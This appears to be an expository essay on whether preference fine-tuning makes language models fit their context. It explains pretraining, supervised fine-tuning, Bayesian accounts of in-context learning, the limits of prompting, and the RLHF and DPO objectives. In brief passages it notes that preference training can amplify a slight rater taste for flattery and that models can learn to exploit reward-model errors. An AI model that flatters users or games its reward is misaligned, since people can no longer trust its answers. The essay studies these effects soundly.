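# Whether preference fine-tuning is needed for context-appropriate language model behaviour

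## The question and the terms it needs

A large language model is a neural network that takes in text and assigns a probability to everything that might come next. Commercial chat assistants start out as such predictors. Their developers then train them further, usually first on example conversations and then on judgments about which of several answers is better. Users expect the finished assistant to adapt its behaviour to the situation, for example by writing differently for a lawyer and a schoolchild, following a company's house rules, or noticing when someone is upset.

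Researchers disagree about what makes a language model's behaviour fit its context. A model trained only to predict text already changes its output when its input changes, so it is unclear whether preference fine-tuning creates this fit, only makes it easier to get, or even reduces it. Part of the dispute comes from ambiguous terms, especially "base model" and "needed".

### From text predictor to assistant

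Language models process text as tokens, which can be whole words, pieces of words or single characters. A typical vocabulary contains 50,000 to 200,000 tokens (Barolo, 2026, *From Tokens to Agents*). The context window is the largest number of tokens a model can process at once. Everything particular to a conversation has to fit inside it, including the operator's standing instructions (the system prompt), the earlier turns and the user's latest message. The model's weights, the numbers learned in training, normally stay the same across conversations. There are therefore two ways to change a model's behaviour, by changing the text in the window or by changing the weights. *In-context adaptation* is a change in behaviour caused by the text alone.

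A language model is first pretrained on trillions of tokens from web pages, books and code. At each position, the network assigns a probability to the token that actually follows, and training adjusts the weights to lower −log p(next token | all tokens before it), averaged over the corpus. The result is a *base model*. The objective does not specifically reward answering questions. Given "Explain photosynthesis in simple terms", a base model may give an explanation, or it may list four more exam questions, because many documents continue that way.

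*Supervised fine-tuning* (SFT) keeps the same loss but trains on prompts paired with responses to imitate. Barolo reports that InstructGPT, an early instruction-following model from OpenAI, used roughly 13,000 demonstrations by human writers, and that later systems often use millions of examples, some of them synthetic. SFT makes the model more likely to answer the prompt, and to use the format and tone of the examples. Each example contains one response and doesn't show what a worse one would look like.

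*Preference fine-tuning* supplies that comparison. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), people rank several responses to the same prompt, and a separate network, the reward model, learns to predict their rankings as a score. The language model then generates responses, and training raises the probability of those that score well. A KL penalty usually limits how far the model's output distribution moves from that of the starting model. Direct preference optimization (DPO) trains the language model directly on pairs of preferred and rejected responses, without a reward model. An AI judge can replace the human raters in either method. *Post-training* covers all training after pretraining, and a *tuned model* is one that has been through it.

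In *Olmo 3*, Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues (2025) released the data and intermediate models for every stage of an open model family from the Allen Institute for AI. The table tracks the version that writes out its reasoning before it answers.

| Stage | What goes in | Amount |
|---|---|---|
| Pretraining | Web pages, academic PDFs and other text | Up to 5.9 trillion tokens |
| Midtraining | Selected maths, code and question-answering text, plus instruction data and reasoning traces | 100 billion tokens |
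| Long-context extension | Long documents, which stretch the window from 8,192 to 65,536 tokens | 50 or 100 billion tokens, depending on model size |
| SFT | Prompts with full responses | About 2.3 million examples |
| DPO | Prompts with a preferred and a rejected response | 200,000 prompts |
| Reinforcement learning | Prompts with an automatic checker or an AI judge | About 100,000 prompts |

The names of the training stages can be misleading. Ettinger and colleagues included instruction data in midtraining to prepare the model for post-training. Their "base" model has therefore already trained on questions with answers, so assistant-like behaviour in it would not show what predicting ordinary web text can produce. In the DPO stage, the team labelled a response from a large model, Qwen 3 32B, as preferred and one from the much weaker Qwen 3 0.6B as rejected for each prompt, without anyone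 judging the individual answers. The final stage combines rewards from programs that verify a result, such as the answer to a maths problem, with scores from a language model acting as judge, and only the judge's scores are preference judgments.

The distinction between SFT and preference fine-tuning matters because many studies compare a base model with a tuned model that has had both, so a difference between the two models could come from either stage. Checkpoints saved between the stages help to separate their effects, but they are scarce. Laubrock (2026) compared six base models with their tuned versions in *Represented but misread*, and two of the six had checkpoints for the separate stages.

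### One question from three people

Febrile seizures are convulsions that fever can cause in young children. A clinician, a frightened parent whose son is having one, and a ten-year-old who has just watched her brother have one might all ask, "Is a febrile seizure dangerous?" The facts are the same for all three. Most of these seizures stop by themselves within a few minutes and do no lasting harm, but one that lasts more than five minutes is an emergency.

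The right response still differs for each person. The clinician wants the criteria that separate a simple seizure from a complex one, and the signs that point to meningitis. The parent first needs to know to lay the child on his side, time the seizure, and call an ambulance if it does not stop; recurrence rates can come later. The ten-year-old needs to hear, in short words, that she should fetch an adult at once and that her brother will very probably be all right. Each of these answers would fail if given to the wrong person, even if every sentence in it were true.

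A *context shift* is a change in audience, role, task or norms that changes which response is appropriate. If x is the request, c is the rest of the context and A(c, x) is the set of appropriate responses, then moving from c to c′ is a context shift when A(c, x) and A(c′, x) differ. A model with fixed weights θ adapts if its distribution over responses y, p_θ(y | c, x), differs from p_θ(y | c′, x). It behaves *context-appropriately* if its responses fall in A(c, x) before the shift and in A(c′, x) after it. Adapting is a much weaker condition, since a model can change its responses greatly when the context changes and still give inappropriate ones.

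Yousefi, Aiersilan and colleagues (2026), in *Same Question, Different Answers*, show how hard it can be to tell appropriate adaptation from a failing. They put four questions about quitting smoking to six commercial models, posing as twelve personas who differed in age, expertise and smoking history, and counted which of seven kinds of fact each reply contained. All six models mentioned prescription medicines less often to teenage personas than to adult ones, by 32 to 67 percentage points. This is not necessarily a failing, because US guidance does not recommend those medicines for minors. Yousefi and colleagues propose a "factual floor", a core of medical facts that every user should get where relevant while tone and vocabulary vary, and they conclude that the floor itself must take age into account. In five of the six models, self-described experts received fewer facts than novices, which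 might be sensible brevity or a failing. The personas also differed in several ways at once, so the differences in replies cannot be attributed to age or expertise alone. Because the study covers only tuned models, it does not show which stage of training produced these differences.

Somebody has to decide what A(c, x) contains. Leibo, Vezhnevets and colleagues (2024), in *A theory of appropriateness with applications to generative artificial intelligence*, argue that appropriateness depends on the situation, on people's identities and roles, and on culture, and that it does not correspond exactly to moral goodness. They imagine a phone with two apps, one for technical support and one for comedy writing, that run on the same underlying model. The model's capabilities are the same in both, but which jokes a user can reasonably complain about depends on which app they opened. In an experiment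 on context-appropriate behaviour, the standard might come from raters, published guidelines or the researchers' own judgment. If the raters share the tastes of the people whose preferences were used to tune a model, that model may score well partly for that reason.

### What "needed" could mean

Context-appropriate behaviour takes in at least four abilities, and an experiment on one of them says little about the rest.

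The most basic context-appropriate behaviour is acting as an assistant, which means answering the question about seizures rather than continuing it as a forum thread. *In-context alignment* means trying to get a base model to do this through its input, without changing its weights. Huang, Li and colleagues divide this input into format, system prompt and examples in *How Far Can In-Context Alignment Go?*

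A model's default is what it does when the input does not specify a perspective, role or style. A model may also have to follow a context that contradicts its default. For example, a system prompt might say that every reader is a paediatric nurse, and that replies must give drug doses and leave out advice to see a doctor. A model that recommends seeing a doctor by default would have to stop doing so. *In-context steerability* is the ability to use context to depart from the default in this way.

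People often leave the context unstated. "He's gone stiff and he won't look at me" does not mention a parent or fear, and a good answer depends on inferring both. In *A Theory of Appropriateness That Accounts for Norms of Rationality*, Leibo, Vezhnevets and colleagues (2026) distinguish explicit norms, which people can state as rules, from implicit norms, which are hard to put into words, such as how far to stand from someone in conversation. They tie explicit norms to in-context adaptation and implicit norms to long-term memory. Their theory is about human behaviour and models people on language models, so applying it to the models themselves is speculative. If it does apply, an operator's instructions can cover only norms that someone can put into words, such as house rules. Examples in the prompt might convey part of an implicit norm, but the rest would have to be in the weights already,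 and the theory does not specify which stage of training put it there.

Last, several contexts can apply at once and conflict. The nurse's system prompt still applies forty messages into the conversation, when her ten-year-old picks up the phone and types a question. Sterken and Kirkpatrick (2025), in *Conversational Alignment with Artificial Intelligence in Context*, give a more everyday case, a support chat in which a model answers a billing question with troubleshooting steps left over from an earlier software problem. They also describe a user who wants an email to a boss to be formal, but also casual because the two are close friends. Such a request may have no single correct reading, but a model that is formal in one paragraph and chummy in the next fails under every reading.

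For each of these abilities, "the model can do it without preference fine-tuning" could mean three things. The first is that some prompt produces the behaviour. One success establishes this, however long it took to find the prompt, and the failure of any particular prompt does not refute it. The second is that ordinary prompts produce the behaviour, the sort people write when they are not running an experiment. Testing this takes a sample of realistic inputs. The third is that the behaviour is reliable enough to deploy, which depends on how often it fails and how serious the failures are. A prompt that works 98 percent of the time would be a striking result in a paper, but it would fail 20,000 times a day in a service that handles a million daily requests.

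Work on prompting base models shows that one of these senses can apply when another does not. *Is In-Context Learning Sufficient for Instruction Following in LLMs?* examines a method that puts three examples in a base model's prompt. The method gets the model to follow instructions but still performs worse than instruction fine-tuning on a standard benchmark. Adding high-quality examples, some of them picked by an automated search, narrows the gap. Success with a prompt that took a search to find is good evidence that some prompt works, but weak evidence about the prompts people ordinarily write.

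To show that preference fine-tuning is needed, an experiment has to compare a fully tuned model with an equally well-prompted model that has had only supervised fine-tuning (SFT). If a well-prompted base model fails and a fully tuned model succeeds, something in post-training helped, but SFT alone might have been enough.

### Three positions

One position is that preference training gives a model the ability to fit its responses to context. Pretraining favours likely text, which includes many bad answers. SFT then shows the model good answers but, in Barolo's statement of the standard view, does not teach it which responses are better than others. Appropriateness seems to be comparative knowledge of this kind, because the same paragraph is right for the clinician and wrong for the child. Unlike a single demonstration, a judgment between two responses to the child's question can convey this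 information. If this position is correct, an SFT model should make mistakes of fit that persist under prompting and are corrected after the preference stage. A defender has to explain why demonstrations written for many different audiences would not teach the same thing.

On the rival view, preference training makes an existing ability easier to reach. A base model must already produce each register in its place to predict both a medical journal and a children's encyclopaedia, so preference training only has to bring out the right one without an elaborate prompt. *Capability elicitation* is the use of context to bring out what a model already has, and on this view preference training does a similar job permanently, by changing the weights. This is close to the superficial alignment hypothesis, which Laubrock summarises as the claim that post-training mainly teaches format and style. The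 view predicts that a well-prompted base model will come near to a tuned one. Its weak point is reliability, because an ability that shows up only under a carefully built prompt may be of little use to the frightened parent, who will not write one.

On the third view, preference training weakens a model's ability to adapt to context. A reward model trained on many raters' preferences gives higher scores to responses they like on average, and training towards those scores can produce a strong default that persists in unusual contexts. Sterken and Kirkpatrick similarly argue that alignment training gives models a fixed identity at odds with local norms. Leibo and colleagues warn of a "lowest common denominator" model meant to please too many audiences, though they object to aiming for one universal standard, regardless of training method. If the third view is right, a base or SFT model will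 follow some stated contexts better than the same model does after preference training. But some resistance is deliberate, since developers want models not to follow certain instructions, and a test has to separate that from lost flexibility.

All three positions could be right about different abilities. Preference training might give a model steadiness in long conversations, make its existing assistant behaviour easier to elicit, and weaken its response to a system prompt that contradicts its usual behaviour. The positions can also be right about the same ability in different senses. A base model may answer the ten-year-old well under some prompt, while only a tuned model does so reliably enough for a hospital to use on its website.

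## How a pretrained transformer adapts to its context

Nearly all large language models are transformers, neural networks that predict each token from all the tokens before it. How well a transformer's behaviour suits its context depends on what it learned in pretraining, and a given model will fail at some tasks whatever the prompt.

### From input text to a changed prediction

Take the question "Is a febrile seizure dangerous?" under one of two headings, "Questions from Year 5 pupils" or "Revision notes for paediatric trainees". The question and the model's weights are the same in both cases. The heading changes the next-token distribution through these steps:

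1. The model looks up a vector, a list of numbers, for each token and combines it with information about the token's position. Apart from position, the vector for "seizure" does not yet depend on the heading.
2. An attention head multiplies the vector at each position by three fixed matrices, which gives a query q, a key k and a value v. It compares the query at position i with the keys at that position and all earlier ones. Position i then gives position j the share of attention A_ij = exp(q_i·k_j/√d) / Σ_r exp(q_i·k_r/√d), where d is the length of the query and key vectors and r runs over the positions up to i.
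3. The head adds up the values in proportion to those shares, Σ_j A_ij v_j. If the question mark gives a large share to "pupils", information about pupils enters the vector at the question mark.
4. A small feed-forward network transforms the vector at each position separately, and the next layer repeats the procedure on the results.
5. After the last layer, another fixed matrix turns the vector at the final position into a score for every token in the vocabulary, and a softmax turns the scores into probabilities. The model picks a token, appends it to the input and starts again.

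The model computes the attention shares afresh for each input, while the matrices stay fixed. The fifth step also makes the model's own words part of its context. A simple continuation is more likely after "A seizure is when your brain" than after "Simple febrile seizures are generalised".

The architecture allows the heading to influence the answer but does not ensure that the influence is useful. Genewein, Ruoss and colleagues (2025) explain in *Understanding Prompt Tuning and In-Context Learning via Meta-Learning* why next-token training tends to make it useful. Suppose the training data come from many sources τ, such as coins with different biases. The best predictor that has no information about which source produced a sequence x gives it the average probability ξ(x) = Σ_τ P(τ)P(x|τ). Any other predictor π has an expected extra loss of D_KL(ξ‖π), which measures how far π is from ξ and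 is zero only when the two are equal. Lowering the loss therefore moves a network towards ξ, whose predictions adapt to the sequence so far. If all biases are equally likely, ξ gives heads a probability of (h+1)/(n+2) after h heads in n flips, so seven heads in eight flips raise the probability from 50 to 80 percent. A network that matches ξ must adapt its predictions in the same way without changing its weights.

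In *Next-token pretraining implies in-context learning*, Riechers, Bigelow and colleagues (2025) reach a similar conclusion from information theory and confirm it on synthetic data. Both arguments are about contexts like those in training. Genewein and colleagues add that limited data, limited network capacity and imperfect optimisation may prevent a real language model from reaching the ideal.

### The Bayesian account

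Documents differ from one another much as the coins do. A short biography usually moves from a name to a nationality to an occupation, and a model that predicts biographies well has to pick up early on that it is in one. Xie, Liang and colleagues (2021), in *An Explanation of In-context Learning as Implicit Bayesian Inference*, argue that prompting with examples draws on the same ability. After "Albert Einstein was German" and "Mahatma Gandhi was Indian", the language model GPT-3 gives "Polish" the highest probability as the continuation of "Marie Curie was". On their account, the model behaves as if it infers what kind of document it is in:

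p(y | c) = Σ_z p(y | c, z) p(z | c)

Here c is the context, y is the continuation and z is the kind of document. By Bayes' rule, p(z | c) is proportional to p(c | z)p(z), which is the probability of the context in that kind of document times how common that kind is.

Suppose a model's pretraining data contain nine pages about seizures for adults for every one for children. The prior odds are then 9 to 1 against a children's page. Suppose also that certain cues, such as a very short sentence or the word "tummy", are each three times as common on children's pages, so that each cue multiplies the odds of a children's page by three. Finally, let the next word be "shaking" 42 percent of the time on children's pages and 2 percent of the time on adult ones. The formula then gives:

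| Cues so far | Odds, children's to adult | Probability of a children's page | Probability that "shaking" comes next |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 to 9 | 10% | 6% |
| 1 | 3 to 9 | 25% | 12% |
| 2 | 9 to 9 | 50% | 22% |
| 3 | 27 to 9 | 75% | 32% |

A fourth cue would bring the probability of a children's page to 90 percent. Each cue multiplies the odds by the same factor, but the probability changes most when it is near 50 percent. The calculation treats the cues as independent once the kind of page is known. In real text, "tummy" and "mummy" tend to occur together, so the second should change the odds less.

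Fine-tuning could change p(z), so that the model needs fewer cues to give a kind of response it could already produce. It could also change p(y | c, z), which is what the model writes once the kind of document is settled, and only this change would give the model something it lacked.

Xie and colleagues proved their claim for an idealised case. They assumed that documents come from a mixture of hidden Markov models, simple generators in which an unseen state determines each token, and that the language model has learned this mixture exactly. A prompt made of examples differs from ordinary documents, since biographies rarely jump from "German" to "Mahatma Gandhi". Xie and colleagues showed that the weight of each wrong concept still shrinks exponentially as examples accumulate, provided that each example adds more information about the right concept than the unusual transitions between examples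 obscure. The right concept must also have been in the pretraining mixture.

They then trained small transformers and LSTMs, an older type of network, on synthetic text. Accuracy rose with the number and length of the examples, and the hidden concepts in the training text were crucial. Larger networks learned better in context than smaller ones with the same pretraining loss, which the theory does not explain. A later theoretical paper, *In-Context Learning Is Provably Bayesian Inference* (2025), argues that uncertainty about the task in the prompt, as well as pretraining, limits performance.

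### Belief dynamics in language models

Bigelow, Wurgaft and colleagues (2025), in *Belief Dynamics Reveal the Dual Nature of In-Context Learning and Activation Steering*, tested a version of the account on real language models, mainly Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. They filled the prompt with up to 128 exchanges in which the assistant said whether it would make a given statement, always answering as a particular persona would, such as a narcissist or a moral nihilist. They then measured the probability that the next yes or no would match the persona. They combined this with activation steering, which adds a fixed vector to the network's internal activations to push its output towards a trait. Their model of the results is

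log o = b + a·m + γN^(1−α)

where o is the odds that the model adopts the persona, N is the number of examples and m is the strength of the steering. The fitted constant b stands for the starting odds, and a and γ set the effect of steering and of examples. If α is above zero, later examples count for less than earlier ones. Converting the log odds into a probability gives a sigmoid, an S-shaped curve that is flat at first, then steep, then flat again.

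The seizure pages are a special case of this equation, with b = −log 9, γ = log 3, m = 0 and α = 0. Without steering, the probability reaches 50 percent at N* = (−b/γ)^(1/(1−α)), which is two cues. If α were 0.5, N* would be four cues.

Across five persona datasets, the equation's predictions for held-out data correlated with the measured probabilities at r = 0.98, and predicted crossover points correlated with observed ones at r = 0.97. The held-out data were other steering strengths for the same personas, so the fit shows that the curve interpolates well, but not whether it could predict results for a new persona. Bigelow and colleagues also fitted averages over many prompts, and took the discount α from earlier observations that the effect of examples follows a power law. An ideal Bayesian who treated the examples as independent would not discount them. The results are therefore good evidence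 that examples add up on a log-odds scale, but weaker evidence that the network performs Bayesian inference.

All of these models had been through post-training, which tends to suppress some of the personas, yet examples in the prompt could still bring them out. This fits the idea that tuning lowers the prior for a behaviour without removing the ability. But Bigelow and colleagues chose datasets on which they expected nearly 100 percent matching within 128 examples, so the result does not show how many tuned defaults examples could override. In 2026, Berczi, Kim and colleagues fitted the same kind of curve to the larger Llama 3.3 70B, using biographical facts about a historical figure as the examples. Lists of German cities or bird names, which suggest no familiar persona, produced essentially no shift.

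### Where the Bayesian account fails

Any consistent set of probabilities satisfies the formula containing z, so agreement with it shows at most that the model's probabilities are consistent. A real test needs to be based on more specific predictions about which probabilities the model should assign.

*Is In-Context Learning in Large Language Models Bayesian?* (Falck, Wang and Holmes, 2024) tests its title question with data whose order carries no information, such as coin flips. A model that has seen 50 flips cannot learn anything more about the coin from flips it generates itself. Its forecast for flip 51 should therefore equal its average forecast for flip 60. Statisticians call this the martingale property: p(Z_{n+1} = z | Z_1…Z_n) = p(Z_{n+k} = z | Z_1…Z_n) for every k.

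Falck and colleagues had Llama 2 7B, Mistral 7B and several GPT models continue such sequences. Most models passed when they generated 25 coin flips after being given 50, with GPT-4 the main exception. Failures were more common when they generated 100. On numbers drawn from a bell curve, every model tested except GPT-3.5 clearly failed, even on short continuations. GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 also failed a version that described patients' symptoms and diseases in words. The largest GPT-3 did better on the coin flips than GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, and Falck and colleagues suggest that instruction tuning may be why. The models also differ in other ways, so this is only weak evidence that post-training moves a model away from Bayesian prediction.

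They conclude that in-context learning in these models is not Bayesian. That follows for data whose order is irrelevant, but order matters in ordinary documents and in the artificial ones used in the proof by Xie and colleagues. A model that treats fifty coin flips as a stretch of web text could fail the martingale test and still be doing Bayesian inference over kinds of document. This defence makes the Bayesian account harder to refute, and therefore less informative, unless someone specifies the kinds of document beforehand. *Position* (2026) similarly argues that Bayesian inference is testable in controlled settings, but that for pretrained language models it is often unclear what the single correct Bayesian answer would be. *From Drift to Coherence* (2026) treats this as part of the more general question of whether a next-step predictor trained without any hidden variable can still correspond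 to one.

Another approach is to ask models for their probabilities directly. In *From Prompts to Posteriors*, Filbry, Melo and Gal (2026) gave models the prior odds of eight fictional classes of protein, the probability of every experimental result, and the outcomes of up to six experiments. Five open models, answering without reasoning, gave probabilities far from the correct posterior, and their success at identifying the protein was at least 30 percent lower than an ideal Bayesian experimenter's. With reasoning switched on, the three models that supported it came close to the exact answer. In a harder version with no closed-form solution, Gemini 2.5 Pro made up simulation results until it could run code, after which it matched the ideal experimenter.

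Reasoning adds text to the context without changing the weights. Later predictions can draw on that text, so a model that gets an answer wrong in one step can get it right in many. But a model's stated odds are not the same as its next-token probabilities, and a model that states the odds badly may still weigh different kinds of document sensibly when it writes.

### Misleading cues

Even perfect Bayesian inference goes wrong when cues meant something else in the training data. Suppose that in the pretraining data, each short, misspelt sentence is three times as likely to come from a child as from an adult. A father typing with one hand while his son convulses writes the same way. If frightened adults write such sentences as often as children do, three of them should leave the probability that the user is a child at its initial 10 percent. A model that has learned the old ratio raises it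 to 75 percent and tells the father to find a grown-up. The cue is *spurious*, and a change like this between training and use is called distribution shift.

*In-Context Adaptation*, a paper from the machine-learning conference ICLR 2026, tested transformers on a benchmark adapted from invariant learning, which looks for relationships that hold in every environment. Transformers trained on next-token prediction were prone to spurious correlations and failed to reason effectively in unfamiliar settings. Reconstructing the context improved the results significantly, so at least part of the problem lay in how the context presented the evidence rather than in missing knowledge.

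*In-context Learning in Presence of Spurious Correlations* (2024) isolates the effect in transformers trained from scratch to classify items from examples in the prompt. Accuracy fell significantly when a feature that correlated with the label in the examples no longer did so in the query. As a remedy, the paper proposes training on contexts that simulate this shift, which changes the weights but uses no preference judgments. Neither study examined audience or tone, and neither indicates how often a large language model mistakes a parent for a child.

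Stating the audience should help. *Context is Environment* (2023) gives the example of a model whose training data lacks the line "You are now speaking to a teenager" but includes many similar lines, from which it can generalise. In Bayesian terms, such a line is very strong evidence. If adults wrote "I'm his dad" 81 times as often as children did, the line would shift the odds from 3 to 1 in favour of a child to 27 to 1 in favour of an adult.

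### What a prompt cannot do

A better prompt might fix misread cues, but other limits come from the fixed weights. *When Do Prompting and Prefix-Tuning Work?* (Petrov, Torr and Bibi, 2023) analyses prefix-tuning, which places freely chosen vectors in front of the input at every layer. Any text prompt is equivalent to some such prefix, so the limits of prefixes also apply to text prompts.

For a prefix one position long, the attention equation gives A′_ij = A_ij(1 − A′_i0), where A′_i0 is the share of attention that position i now gives to the prefix. Every other share shrinks by the same factor. If the question mark gave 60 percent of its attention to "seizure" and 30 percent to "dangerous", a prefix that takes half of the total leaves 30 and 15 percent, still two to one. Within that layer, the prefix can only mix a fixed vector into the output. This can change attention in later layers,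 but in more restricted ways than new weights could.

Petrov and colleagues showed what this means in very small transformers:

- A model trained to sort digits in ascending order scored 0 percent on descending order with a trained prefix, and 85 percent after full fine-tuning.
- A model trained on a mixture of four tasks chose among them at random, with about 25 percent accuracy on each. A prefix for any one task raised accuracy on it to between 90 and 98 percent.
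- With a prefix, a deeper model trained on the same four tasks could combine two of them, sorting and adding one, with 93 percent accuracy. It managed only 1 percent on a new task that required counting repeated digits.

In a separate comparison on the counting task, a small weight change with as many adjustable parameters as the prefix reached 92 percent, while the prefix stayed at 0. In these results, a prompt can select or combine skills from pretraining but may fail to add a new one. Petrov and colleagues leave open how far this applies to large models. *PrefixMemory-Tuning* (2025) reports that prefixes shift attention patterns significantly in large language models, and that longer prefixes shift them more. This is compatible with the equation, which lets a prefix take any amount of attention away from the content, but it shows that a limit on one layer does not necessarily make the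 effect on the whole model small.

Genewein and colleagues found a different limit. They trained small networks on coins of every bias, then looked for a prefix that would prepare the networks for one target. For a single coin that lands heads 20 percent of the time, a prefix of six free vectors made the prediction optimal, but no sequence of six flips did. For a target that was half the time a 20 percent coin and half the time an 80 percent coin, no prefix was good enough, even with 25 vectors, while changing the weights worked. Prefixes failed because evidence for one coin counts against the other, and an even mix of heads and tails suggests a 50 percent coin instead. A language model may avoid this limit if its pretraining included the mixture as a separate task, though Genewein and colleagues note that it is hard to say what counts as a new task at the scale of language model pretraining.

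*Training-Free Universal Approximation by Prompting Random Transformers* (Hsu and Lai, 2026) proves that the right vectors in front of the input can make even an untrained one-layer attention network approximate a broad class of smooth functions. The survey *On the Universality of Transformer Architectures* (2025) describes a similar result for prefixes on suitably pretrained models. Text prompts are far more restricted than the prompts in these theorems, which can be made of arbitrary vectors that don't correspond to any text. For example, with a vocabulary of three tokens, there are 27 ways to assign a one-token answer to each one-token question, but the three possible one-token text prompts can select at most three of them.

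Yu, Liu and colleagues (2026) prove in *On the Capability and Limitation of Hard Prompt* that, for some sets of questions, no transformer with fixed weights can produce every possible set of answers through text prompts of reasonable length. Prompts much shorter than the task rarely help a model that fails without one. When the prompt is much longer than the task, it tends to outweigh the question, so the model gives the same answer to all questions that have the same length and last token. Deployed assistants commonly answer short questions under long system prompts, so this last theorem cannot describe every trained model.

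Yu and colleagues also prove that deciding whether a suitable prompt exists is NP-complete, so no known method solves every case in a reasonable time. Even a long search may therefore miss a prompt that works. A prompt that the search does find may work only on the questions used to find it. They show that the number of test questions has to grow roughly in proportion to the length of the prompt before its success carries over to new questions.

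## What preference training changes, and what it adds to supervised fine-tuning

SFT and preference fine-tuning both change a model's weights, which prompting cannot do, so the limits of prompting are not in themselves a reason to collect preference data. Preference fine-tuning differs from SFT mainly in its objective.

### The RLHF objective and its optimum

Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022) introduced InstructGPT and set out what became the standard recipe in *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*. They applied supervised fine-tuning to GPT-3, trained a reward model on rankings of responses to about 33,000 prompts, and then used the reinforcement learning algorithm PPO on 31,000 prompts that needed no human labels.

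The reward model gives each response y to a request x in context c a score r(c, x, y). Most reward models rely on the Bradley–Terry model, which turns a difference in scores into the probability that a rater picks one response over another:

P(y₁ preferred to y₂ | c, x) = σ(r(c, x, y₁) − r(c, x, y₂)), where σ(t) = 1/(1 + e^(−t))

Raters should pick a response 73 percent of the time if it leads by one point, and 90 percent of the time if it leads by 2.2 points. Training adjusts the scores to make the raters' actual choices as probable as possible.

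Preference training depends only on the differences between the scores of responses to the same prompt. In *Direct Preference Optimization*, Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023) show that shifting every score by an amount that depends only on the prompt changes neither the predicted preferences nor the behaviour that training aims for. A reward model that scores every answer lower by the same amount when the reader is a child rather than a clinician therefore does not train the language model to answer the two differently. The language model learns to adapt only if the context changes the score differences between responses.

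For each context and request, RLHF looks for the distribution π over responses that maximises

E_π[r(c, x, y)] − (1/β) KL(π ‖ π₀)

Here π₀ is the model that training starts from, usually the SFT model, and KL(π ‖ π₀) is the average of log π(y | c, x) − log π₀(y | c, x) over responses drawn from π. A larger β means a weaker penalty, as in *What Is Lost in Post-Training?* (Dierking, Shapira and Boehmer, 2026). Rafailov and colleagues use β for what is 1/β here, so a larger β in their paper means a stronger penalty.

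The optimum takes a few lines to derive:

1. Writing out the KL term and collecting everything under one average turns the objective into −(1/β) E_π[log(π / (π₀ exp(βr)))].
2. The product π₀ exp(βr) does not sum to one over the responses. Dividing it by its sum, Z(c, x) = Σ_y π₀(y | c, x) exp(βr(c, x, y)), gives a proper distribution π*.
3. The objective is then (1/β) log Z − (1/β) KL(π ‖ π*).
4. Z does not depend on π, and a KL divergence is never negative and is zero only when its two distributions are equal. The best choice of π is therefore π* itself:

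π*(y | c, x) = π₀(y | c, x) exp(βr(c, x, y)) / Z(c, x)

*Agentic Monte Carlo* (2026) gives the same proof for agents that act over many steps. For two responses A and B, the normalising constant Z cancels, so training multiplies the odds of B against A by exp(β(r_B − r_A)).

Preference training adds this multiplication to imitation. Suppose that a tenth of the demonstrations written for children use textbook language. An SFT model that fits them perfectly will use it a tenth of the time too. If raters dislike textbook language, and the reward gap multiplies the odds against it by 100, the rate falls to about 0.1 percent. That reduction could decide whether the model is reliable enough to deploy in a public service with many young users.

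Dierking and colleagues point out that the same multiplication exaggerates small preferences. If 55 percent of raters prefer A to B, the Bradley–Terry gap is 0.2 points. A model that initially chooses A and B equally often will, after training, choose A 55 percent of the time when β is 1, 88 percent when β is 10 and 98 percent when β is 20. Training would exaggerate a slight preference for flattery among the raters in the same way.

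### DPO

DPO reaches the same optimum without a separate reward model. Rearranging the formula for π* gives the reward in terms of the two models:

r(c, x, y) = (1/β) [log(π*(y | c, x) / π₀(y | c, x)) + log Z(c, x)]

Z involves a sum over every possible response, which is far too large to compute. But the Bradley–Terry model uses only the difference between two rewards for the same prompt, so Z drops out. Rafailov and colleagues could therefore train the language model directly on pairs of a preferred response y_w and a rejected response y_l, with the loss

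−log σ((1/β) [log(π(y_w | c, x) / π₀(y_w | c, x)) − log(π(y_l | c, x) / π₀(y_l | c, x))])

Each update raises the probability of the preferred response, y_w, and lowers that of the rejected response, y_l. The update is larger when the model ranks the rejected response higher. Rafailov and colleagues found that the model could degenerate without this weighting.

SFT on the preferred responses would make only the half of the DPO update that pushes their probability up, not the half that pushes the probability of the rejected responses down. But the DPO loss depends only on the two responses relative to each other, so it does not directly require the preferred response to become more probable than it was before training.

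### Preference training as conditioning

The formula for π* has the form of Bayes' rule. In *RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference*, Korbak, Perez and Buckley (2022) read π₀ as the prior, exp(βr) as the evidence and π* as the posterior. On this reading, RLHF updates the model's distribution over responses on the information that people would rate the response highly. A prompt also updates the distribution on new information, but only for one conversation, while the update from RLHF is permanent. *Conditioning Predictive Models* (2023) adds that a strong KL penalty keeps the update modest, while a weak one makes it almost as large as if the information from the reward were certain.

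The reading also explains why the penalty is needed. Korbak and colleagues note that without it, the optimal policy puts all its probability on the highest-scoring response, or splits it among responses that tie for the highest score. This happens even if the reward captures human preferences perfectly.

Although π* multiplies the starting model's probabilities, this doesn't limit which responses preference training can bring out, because a softmax gives every response some probability. How far training moves the model is more informative. To make a model always give a kind of response that it used to give with probability p, training has to move it by a KL divergence of log(1/p), which is 2.3 nats (the unit for natural logarithms) if p is one in ten and 20.7 nats if p is one in a billion. The smaller move looks like elicitation, while the larger one is hard to distinguish from teaching the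 model something new.

Real training may also miss the optimum. Korbak and colleagues say their account does not explain why reward in RLHF experiments rises roughly in line with the square root of the KL divergence. They also take the reward model as given, although language models can learn to exploit its errors. *Conditioning Predictive Models* reports that an explicit KL penalty often makes little difference compared with stopping training early, and some recent recipes leave the penalty out.

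### When a prompt could replace the training

Suppose someone adds a text s, perhaps a system prompt, to the input of the starting model. It replaces the training exactly if it produces π*, which means that for every response

π₀(y | s, c, x) / π₀(y | c, x) = exp(βr(c, x, y)) / Z(c, x)

The prompt has to raise or lower each response's probability in proportion to exp(βr). Getting the best response right is not enough. Take three kinds of answer to the frightened parent:

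| Answer | Starting model | exp(βr) | After training | After a prompt that only promotes first aid |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Textbook definition | 60% | 1 | 27% | 36% |
| Reassurance only | 30% | 2 | 27% | 18% |
| First aid | 10% | 10 | 45% | 45% |

The prompt matches the effect of the training for first aid, but it gives too many definitions. To replace the training in general, the same prompt would also have to produce the right factors for the clinician and the ten-year-old, for whom the rewards are different. An instruction such as "answer in the way that suits this reader" might do this if the model can already predict accurately what suits each reader.

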